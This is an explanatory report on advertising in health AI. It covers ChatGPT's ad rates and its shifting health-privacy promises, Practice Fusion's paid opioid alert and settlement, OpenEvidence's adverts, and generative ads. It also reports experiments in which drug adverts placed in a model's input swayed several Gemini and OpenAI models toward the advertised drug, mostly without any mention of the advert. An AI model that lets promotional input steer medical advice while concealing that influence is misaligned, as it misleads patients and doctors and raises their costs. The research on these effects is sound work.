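The marketing software company SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States and collected the results on 23 July. According to Search Engine Journal, adverts appeared for 12,974 of them (25.94%). In the health care category, the rate was 28.69%.

This does not show that OpenAI broke its rules. SE Ranking chose prompts with a commercial purpose and did not publish the full list, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them disclosed a sensitive condition. A prompt comparing electric toothbrushes and one describing the user's tumour could both be classed as health care, but only the second would clearly be off limits to ads.

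Adverts appeared on 28.76% of prompts in the news and politics category, even though OpenAI bans political adverts. The category is misleading because many of those prompts were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions.

SE Ranking found adverts on only 2.64% of health care searches in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine. But it collected those results 23 days earlier and used search terms chosen for Google's advertising system, so the tenfold difference is only a rough comparison. SE Ranking also sells software for tracking these adverts, so it benefits from interest in them.

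A better test of the rules would use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user reveals an illness. Researchers could ask which blood pressure monitor is most accurate, then ask again after saying they had just had a stroke. They would need to repeat each pair many times, since an advert may be missing only because no company bid for that conversation.

### Adverts and connected medical records

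ChatGPT's health feature can read a user's medical records, which makes the rules on advertising more important. In June, when the feature was a separate space within ChatGPT, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* stated that the company showed no adverts there and did not use health conversations, files or memories for advertising.

In July, when OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in ordinary conversations, it promised not to use those records, or conversations that use them, to target adverts. OpenAI repeated that promise in early November on its help page *Health in ChatGPT*.

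OpenAI narrowed the promise later that month. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, says the company does not target adverts using data synced from connected accounts, but no longer extends this to conversations that refer to the data. OpenAI made the same change to its help page. Neither page now says whether adverts can appear in the health feature, although the rule on sensitive conditions would exclude them from many conversations there.

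OpenAI still promises not to use users' health records to target adverts, but information from the records might influence adverts indirectly. For example, if a user's records list a nut allergy, ChatGPT might mention it while recommending a restaurant. According to OpenAI's October help page, personalised adverts can draw on the current conversation, "including personalized model responses". The advertising system could then use the mention of the allergy without accessing the records.

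Synced records could also influence adverts through ChatGPT's memories. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from these records, but it can create them from conversations that use the records, and memories can inform personalised adverts. This is possible under OpenAI's published wording, but the wording is not evidence that OpenAI has done it, and the company may have technical limits that its pages do not describe.

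The November change to the advertising promise may have been a side effect of a change to the promise on model training. The earlier promise covered both in the same sentence. OpenAI now allows itself to use some of these conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, and says this will make ChatGPT a better health assistant. If the advertising promise changed only because OpenAI rewrote that sentence, the company could easily restore it.

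When ChatGPT Health launched, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warned that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time (*ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, EPIC, 2026). That is broadly right for much of the country but overstated for some states. OpenAI accepts in its privacy notice that some of this health information may fall under Washington's and Nevada's health data laws. The FTC can also act against a company that breaks a promise still in force.

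### Hospital campaigns and advertising revenue

Hospitals have already begun to advertise under the new rules. Pennic (2026) reported on 24 November, in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, that WebMD Ignite, a health marketing company, was running advertising campaigns on ChatGPT for American hospitals. One of the first promotes heart care at a leading academic medical centre. WebMD Ignite tests different messages, locations and types of conversation, while OpenAI decides which hospitals may advertise, approves the adverts and controls where they appear.

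Under the November rules, the hospital could advertise to someone looking for a cardiologist in their city, but probably not to someone describing their own heart failure. It could not advertise open-heart surgery, because OpenAI bans adverts for invasive procedures. An advert for a heart clinic could still help someone who has put off seeing a doctor, much as television adverts for statins brought in new patients.

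WebMD Ignite selects campaigns based partly on which services a hospital wants to expand. Those may be services that local patients lack, or the most profitable ones. The report on the launch includes no results for patients.

ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annualised $1 billion by 31 August. Channel Insider's *ChatGPT Ads Reach $1 Billion as OpenAI Expands Self-Service Access* explains that this figure projects one month's revenue over a full year, so OpenAI was earning about $83 million a month from ads. The annualised figure was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*.

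Advertising was still a small part of OpenAI's business. SiliconANGLE reported in August that the company's total revenue was heading for more than $40 billion a year, about 40 times its advertising revenue. Health adverts must account for an even smaller share. But PPC Land reports that OpenAI was internally targeting $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. At August's rate, it would earn only about $330 million from adverts in the last four months of the year, so it had a strong reason to find new advertisers.

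### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Other companies have made different choices about adverts and chatbots.

| Company | Use of adverts | Position on health |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Below ChatGPT's answers, and in a test while it creates images | None in conversations about a sensitive condition, but some approved health advertisers elsewhere |
| Google | In AI Overviews and AI Mode, but no plans in January 2026 for its Gemini chatbot | Began a small American test of health care adverts by June 2026 |
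| Meta | Uses chats with Meta AI to target adverts on its social media platforms | Says it does not use conversations about health |
| Anthropic | None in conversations with its chatbot, Claude | No separate health rule needed |

Google already sold adverts beside search results, so it could extend that system to its AI answers. Horst writes that Google excluded health care when it announced adverts for AI Mode in May 2025, then began testing health adverts about a year later. OpenAI also started with broad limits on health adverts and later relaxed them. However, two days before OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January, Google said it had no current plans for adverts in its chatbot app, Gemini, according to Fortune (2026).

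*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that Meta announced it would use text and voice conversations with its AI to target adverts elsewhere on its platforms, except in the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea. This targeting depends less on what someone is asking at that moment, since a user could discuss hiking with Meta AI and later see adverts for boots on Instagram.

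Meta says it excludes health, political views and sexual orientation, but it is unclear how the company decides what counts as health. A question about hiking with a bad knee could reasonably be classified as a health question or not. The Flo case also gives users some reason for doubt, because Meta received reproductive health data through its code despite telling developers not to send it.

Anthropic promises not to show sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, let advertisers influence Claude's answers or include product placements that users did not request. This removes the incentive to show more adverts, but Anthropic still has other commercial interests. It used its refusal as a selling point in Super Bowl adverts that ridiculed OpenAI. Without advertising revenue, it also has to fund free use from other income or limit it. Anthropic, like OpenAI, could change its policy.

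### The case for adverts and the pressure to relax the rules

OpenAI mainly defends adverts by saying that they help pay for free access. This matters for health because people who cannot afford a subscription may also struggle to afford a doctor. Users who dislike adverts can pay for a higher plan, or stay on the free plan without adverts but with fewer messages and without some features, such as image generation.

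So far, adverts pay for only a small part of this free access, which in 2026 still depends much more on investors and paying customers. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users in August, so its annualised advertising revenue came to less than a dollar per user. The figure would be higher if it included only people who see adverts, and it is growing quickly.

OpenAI also says that it labels adverts, keeps them separate from answers and gives advertisers no say in what ChatGPT writes. If this separation holds, an advert for a supplement cannot make ChatGPT recommend it. However, critics such as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights fear that commercial influence can reach the answers.

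But labelling adverts does not remove OpenAI's conflict of interest in deciding which conversations can carry them. OpenAI has more space to sell each time it allows adverts in another type of conversation. It should decide whether someone is too vulnerable to see an advert based on that person's interests, but it earns money from the advert only if it decides that they are not.

*Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four participants examined a hypothetical chatbot that sold adverts based on intimate conversations. They worried that someone who disclosed a gambling problem might see casino promotions, and that users could not tell when a recommendation served an advertiser. OpenAI bans gambling adverts, which addresses the casino example, but its rules cannot remove the underlying concern because the same company offers support to users and sells access to their attention.

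In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of AI and advertising "uniquely unsettling" and described adverts as a "last resort", according to Proton, which sells privacy software. The later decision to run adverts suggests that OpenAI's need for revenue came to outweigh his reluctance, though it did not break a promise, because he had not ruled them out.

The changes to the health rules are weaker evidence of motive. OpenAI relaxed a limit within three months of announcing it, which is consistent with pressure to increase revenue. But a cautious company might also begin with a ban on all health topics and relax it after learning to distinguish a question about knee braces from one about cancer. OpenAI called the April change "more precise" and had said in February that it would expand as its safeguards improved. It still refuses money from alcohol, tobacco and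 gambling companies.

Records of how often the software misclassified sensitive conversations before April could help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI's managers relaxed the rule without checking the error rate, or after learning that it was high, that would be strong evidence that they put revenue first. If they waited until the software passed a demanding test, the case that they acted cautiously would be much stronger, even though the company also stood to profit.

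## How sponsors influence clinical software and its advice

OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence what ChatGPT writes, but sponsors have had more influence over other clinical software. A drug company can pay for a tool that finds patients for its product, pay for software to recommend the product, or buy an advert beside the software's advice. Doctors can see the advert, but they may never learn that a company paid for the tool or the recommendation.

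### Paying for a tool that finds patients

Some Canadian companies make money from the medical records of family doctors' patients. *The Primary Care Medical Record Industry in Canada* (Spithoff, Vesely and colleagues, 2025) describes how, drawing on 22 public documents and interviews with 19 people, eight of them data broker employees. In the older arrangement, a broker obtains records from a chain of clinics, removes details that identify patients, and sells its analysis. One employee said more than 90% of requests for this data came from drug companies. The companies used it, for example, to show regulators how many people needed a treatment.

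In a newer arrangement, the broker owns the clinics, and drug companies sponsor algorithms that search the records for patients with a particular condition. If a doctor agrees to take part, the broker runs the algorithm on records that have numbers instead of names. It then gives the doctor the names of the selected patients, along with treatment recommendations based on published guidelines. The broker pays the doctor for time spent reviewing them.

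The recommendations do not name a drug, but an employee said there was "probably just one drug" for many of the conditions, so the sponsor could expect to gain. One doctor said clinic managers asked doctors to check whether each patient was a good candidate for that specific medicine. The broker had to find a minimum number of patients, or the sponsor would probably cut its funding the next quarter.

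The broker had hundreds of algorithms, according to two employees, but gave priority to running those with a sponsor, because the sponsor "pays the team". One employee could remember only one time the broker ran an algorithm that no drug company had sponsored.

Testing a sponsored algorithm for accuracy would not reveal the sponsor's influence. The algorithm might find the right patients every time, and the sponsor's drug might help all of them. The influence harms patients whose problems attract no sponsor. Few drug companies would pay for an algorithm that finds people who could safely stop a medicine or switch to a cheap generic, and doctors who spend time reviewing a sponsor's list have less time for those people.

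Several people in the industry thought the benefits outweighed the risks. One employee described patients who had long been unwell before an algorithm suggested a condition their doctor could check for. This is a serious argument, especially for rare diseases that family doctors seldom see. Others said that doctors still make the final decision. Spithoff and colleagues reply that doctors who work for a large company may feel obliged to serve its aims, even without realising it.

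No interviewee knew of any attempt to ask patients for consent. The researchers did not interview patients or measure prescriptions or health outcomes, so their study shows how sponsors set priorities but not whether patients fared worse.

A sponsor can even gain from a tool that never recommends its product. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* describes how American opioid makers, facing criticism over addiction and overdoses, blamed misuse mainly on patients and doctors. Drug companies also helped promote NarxCare, an algorithm that uses patients' prescription records, despite limited evidence for it. Whether or not it works, a tool for identifying high-risk patients fits the companies' account of the crisis.

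### Paying for a recommendation

Practice Fusion gave American doctors free medical records software and funded itself through drug advertising, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *$145 Million Settlement Shows the Depth of Government’s Effort* (2020). The company also sold influence over the software's clinical alerts. In 2016 Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, paid it nearly $1 million for an alert intended to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids.

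Practice Fusion's software showed the alert to doctors who prescribe pain medication, according to Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government’s Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification*. Doctors saw a menu of treatments and could click a button to create a treatment plan. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* notes that the menu presented opioids as equal to exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy and other painkillers, which had better evidence for chronic pain.

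Doctors could not tell from the screen that a drug company was involved. Purdue's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, but Practice Fusion presented it as objective medical guidance, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty*.

The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that the alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and spring 2019. Laine and Doctor (2020) write that it led doctors to start more than 700,000 pain care plans in 2016 and 2017, of which 20% to 33%, or at least 140,000, involved opioids. Even if only half of the alerts appeared in those two years, fewer than one in 100 led to a plan, but the software reached so many patients that the total was still large.

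Many of these patients would have received opioids anyway, but *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* estimates that there were tens of thousands of additional prescriptions for extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion had estimated that the alert could bring its sponsor, Purdue, nearly 3,000 new customers and $11.3 million in sales, more than ten times what Purdue paid.

### What the Practice Fusion settlement established

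In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations. Prosecutors charged it with breaking the Anti-Kickback Statute and conspiring to do so. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly accept anything of value in return for recommending or arranging purchases that a federal health programme pays for. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the advice was wrong or that a patient came to harm.

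The charges ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors do not pursue a case as long as the company meets certain terms. Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked for and received kickbacks from an opioid company in exchange for using its software to influence prescriptions. It had to pay a fine of about $25.4 million and give up $959,700, according to a filing by its parent company, Veradigm (2020).

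Most of the settlement, about $118.6 million, resolved civil claims. Some of these alleged that drug companies had sponsored 13 other alerts to increase sales, and others that Practice Fusion had misrepresented its software's features to get it certified. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History* states that the civil claims are only allegations, apart from the conduct the company admitted. That conduct involved one alert, so the claims about the other 13 remain unproven.

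Purdue pleaded guilty later in 2020 to conspiring with Practice Fusion, among other crimes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma LP Pleads Guilty* calls this the first time a drug company had been found guilty over its relationship with a health records company.

There is plenty of direct evidence of a commercial motive behind Practice Fusion's alert, whereas such evidence is scarce for Watson for Oncology, Epic's sepsis model and ChatGPT Health. Practice Fusion promoted the alert to its sponsor by promising a good return on investment. It also had to publish documents about its conduct, and more than 400 are on the website.

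The settlement was about 150 times what Purdue had paid, although part of it covered other matters. A settlement that large is a much stronger deterrent than the small penalties for sharing health data with advertisers. But it came only after the alert had been running for about three years, and it depended on investigators discovering a private deal.

The agreement allowed sponsored alerts but required an independent organisation to approve each one before Practice Fusion could use it. This is a reasonable compromise, because a sponsor's interests can coincide with a patient's. For example, a vaccine maker might pay for a reminder that helps doctors notice overdue vaccinations. An independent reviewer could check that reminder against medical guidelines, but might not consider whether other useful reminders were missing because nobody had paid for them.

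### Small changes to a threshold

Purdue's alert conflicted with medical guidelines, so an expert who examined it could have noticed the problem. A sponsor might attract less attention by seeking a change that experts would consider reasonable.

Kenneth Mandl, who directs the computational health informatics programme at Boston Children's Hospital, uses the term "biomarkup" for a related problem, commercial influence over how people create, adopt and interpret medical measures that seem objective. According to Palmer (2025), he coined the term after a call with a drug company and the leader of a social network for people with diabetes. The company wanted the network to encourage its members to get a laboratory test that could show whether they needed a helpful drug. Mandl realised that promoting the test was also a way to sell the drug.

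Sponsors could influence alert thresholds in the same way. Suppose software recommends a drug to everyone with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years, and the drug's maker persuades the vendor to lower the threshold to 9%. If 3,000 patients have a risk between 9% and 10%, and the drug costs $500 a year, the change could bring in $1.5 million a year. If the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, about 71 of the 3,000 would avoid one over the ten years. The others would take the drug without that benefit, and some would have side effects.

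Doctors could reasonably disagree about whether the new threshold is worthwhile, so the threshold alone cannot show whether the vendor chose it for patients or for the sponsor. Records of who proposed the change and what evidence they gave would be more useful.

Mandl expects that AI could be manipulated at any stage of development, and not only by drug companies. A hospital, for instance, might use AI that steers doctors towards more profitable care. These are warnings about what could happen, and they do not depend on a documented case of a company altering an AI model in this way.

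Advice can also favour more testing when no sponsor is involved. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that when a chatbot discussed diagnostic tests with patients, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. Developers may prefer this pattern because they could be blamed for a missed disease or a harmful drug, but are rarely blamed for an unnecessary test. Test makers benefit without paying anything. To detect a sponsor's influence, researchers would therefore need to know how a model behaved before the sponsor became involved.

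### Adverts beside OpenEvidence's answers

OpenEvidence, a free search tool for doctors, earns most of its revenue from adverts. Nearly two-thirds of American doctors use it, according to *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article that draws on the Financial Times. The company expects $400 million to $500 million from adverts in 2026, and investors valued it at $15 billion in September.

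OpenEvidence says it answered more than 42 million questions in one month. At that rate, its expected advertising revenue would be 80 cents to $1 per question. In August, ChatGPT's adverts were bringing in less than $1 a year per user. Doctors are worth far more to drug companies because one doctor can prescribe a drug to hundreds of patients.

On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any American hospital could connect its tool to the hospital's electronic records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). This could save doctors time. It would also put the tool where Practice Fusion's alerts appeared, in the record a doctor has open while treating a patient. Both companies have relied on advertising to doctors, but the criminal case against Practice Fusion concerned a paid recommendation, not the ordinary adverts that funded its software.

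An advert can influence a doctor even if it doesn't change the software's answer. If OpenEvidence lists two equally good drugs for high blood pressure and plays a video advert for one of them while the answer loads, the doctor may be more likely to choose that one. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* criticises such adverts, citing guidance from an international committee of medical journal editors that journals should not sell adverts intended to appear beside editorial content about the same product. OpenEvidence is not a journal, although it draws on several. EBSCO has a commercial interest too, since it sells a competing product.

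The editors' rule would be costly for OpenEvidence, because its adverts get their value from matching the doctor's question. As a compromise, it could show adverts only for products unrelated to the search. A doctor asking about blood pressure might then see an advert for an asthma inhaler, but the inhaler's maker would probably pay less to advertise there.

Independent tests of the answers have had mixed results. *User Beware* compared six AI tools on drug doses for patients with kidney problems. Several people asked each tool the same questions more than once. The researchers checked the answers against published research and Lexicomp, a drug reference.

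| Tool | Agreed with published research | Agreed with Lexicomp | Average variation in daily dose when the same person asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108%, leaving out refusals |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 41.7% | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% |

OpenEvidence did best on every measure, but a dose that varies by half when a doctor repeats the question could still be dangerous. The test covered a few patients and one narrow task.

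Stenlund describes two less favourable results. A Mayo Clinic study found that OpenEvidence gave correct, evidence-based recommendations in five patient cases but had a more limited effect on treatment decisions. Another study, published in June, found that OpenEvidence did worse than general models from Google and OpenAI on some clinical tests.

None of these studies tested whether advertisers influence the answers. A tool could agree with published research 94% of the time and still favour its sponsors' drugs whenever the research supports several drugs equally. Researchers could look for this by asking the tool the same questions before, during and after a drug's advertising campaign. They would also need to track its answers about similar drugs that aren't being advertised, because new research can change the answers too.

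### Putting adverts into the answer

Adverts can also become part of what a model writes. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, distinguish static adverts, which look the same to everyone and sit apart from the answer, from generative adverts, which the model writes using sponsored information. They describe several forms that generative adverts could take:

- A product recommendation might put a sponsored remedy in the list when a patient asks what to take for a cough.
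- Product placement might use a brand name where a generic name would do.
- Paid visibility might favour one publisher's research when a doctor asks for evidence.

Wu and Bao also explain how such a system could work. When a user asks a question, the model starts two searches at once, one for ordinary information and one for adverts. The advert search may include an auction between advertisers. The system then adds the winning advert to the model's input, and the model writes a single answer from that combined input.

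They propose several safeguards. One would require an answer with sponsored content to be at least a fixed fraction as useful as the answer without it. If the fraction were 95%, sponsored content could reduce an answer's usefulness by up to 5%. Another would require the system to record the source of each part of an answer, so that it can label the sponsored parts and auditors can check them.

In health, keeping such records would matter more than measuring usefulness. If two drugs work equally well and the model recommends one because a sponsor paid, the answer would still pass a test of usefulness. But the patient or insurer may pay more, and without the records nobody will know why.

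Generative adverts could also affect later models. Developers train models partly on users' reactions to earlier answers. Wu and Bao warn that if developers do not properly remove any sponsored content from those answers, a model could keep favouring a product after the sponsor has stopped paying.

Researchers are already working out how to sell and judge such adverts. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) covers how to price them, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) is a benchmark based on people's preferences about adverts in model answers. Such research could help platforms avoid adverts that users dislike, but patients may not object to an advert they cannot recognise.

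### The Lancet Digital Health experiment

In November 2026 Mahmud Omar and colleagues, mostly at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, published a test of whether an advert in a model's input changes its medical advice. According to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), the researchers gave 33 clinical cases written by doctors to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and analysed 258,559 answers.

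In the main experiment in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), each model had to choose one of four drugs for a patient. The researchers presented each case either alone or immediately after a real drug advert, clearly labelled as paid. The advert described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it. The patient's details and the four options stayed the same, so the advert caused any consistent difference between the answers.

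The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advert and 47.6% with it. The increase equals about a fifth of the answers that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

The effect differed greatly between developers. It was more than 20 percentage points for each of Google's three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no clear effect. Language models are therefore not inevitably susceptible to adverts, although the experiment does not show why these three were resistant.

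Adverts did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or of supplements that lack good evidence. The models mostly switched between medically acceptable treatments. This is reassuring about safety, but it also means that a doctor checking the answers one by one would find little wrong.

The harm in such cases may be mainly financial. Suppose 100,000 patients follow a model's advice, and the advertised drug costs $500 a year more than the alternatives. If the share of patients taking it rose from 35% to 47.6%, 12,600 more patients would take it, costing them or their insurers an extra $6.3 million a year. If the advertised drug were cheaper than the alternatives, the same shift would save money.

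The researchers also asked for some answers in free text. Only 29.9% of these mentioned the advert, ranging from 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The other 70% did not necessarily conceal an influence, since the advert may not have affected them. Opus 4.6 mentioned the advert most often and was among the models it did not clearly sway.

When the models chose the advertised drug, their answers repeated 52.7% of the advert's claims, compared with 19.4% in their other answers. Some overlap is expected, because a recommendation and an advert for the same drug will both give its advantages. A better comparison would be with answers in which the models chose the same drug without being shown the advert. The models' stated confidence did not change, so users could not have relied on it as a warning.

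### How far the experiment applies to real chatbots

The researchers put the advert directly into the model's input. A platform avoids this if it keeps adverts separate from answers, as OpenAI says it does. The experiment shows why that separation matters and what could happen if a company abandoned it or a technical fault broke it. It does not show that adverts below ChatGPT's answers change those answers.

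Promotional text can also reach a model when the platform sells no advertising. A patient might paste in a web page that contains an advert, or a chatbot might find a drug company's article while searching the web. The article may not be labelled as clearly as the promotion in the experiment. It is unclear whether unlabelled promotion has a larger or smaller effect, since a model may give less weight to a labelled advert.

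Each conversation in the experiment contained one advert and one question. Real users ask further questions, and may see adverts from competing companies whose effects partly cancel out. A user might ask about price, which could lead the model back to a cheaper drug. The researchers did not test specialised medical tools such as OpenEvidence, or study whether the changed answers affected prescriptions, patients' decisions or health.

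The models date from February 2026, and companies have since released newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the size of the effect may have changed. The results for Claude suggest that newer models could be more resistant, but confirming this would require repeating the test. The researchers recommend that developers and health systems test their models with and without promotional material. This would be inexpensive because it requires only pairs of questions and no patients.

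### Brand bias without an advert

Marketing may influence a model even when its input contains no advert. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models strongly favoured familiar brands over other products with the same active ingredient. The models' choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and, in a simulation, substantially raised the cost of medicines.

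The bias towards famous brands probably arises because they appear more often in the text that models learn from. Drug companies pay for much of that publicity, but they do not have to pay the AI company, which may not intend to favour them. Keeping adverts away from the answers would not remove this bias. A developer could reduce it by training the model to use generic names or by giving it current prices.

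Users can sometimes correct for a sponsor's influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a comparison table defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. A patient could ask for a table of suitable drugs with their prices, benefits and side effects, and a doctor could do the same before prescribing. But the paper identifies harmful sponsored products as an exception that needs policymakers' attention. Patients also won't think to ask for a table unless they suspect a sponsor's influence.
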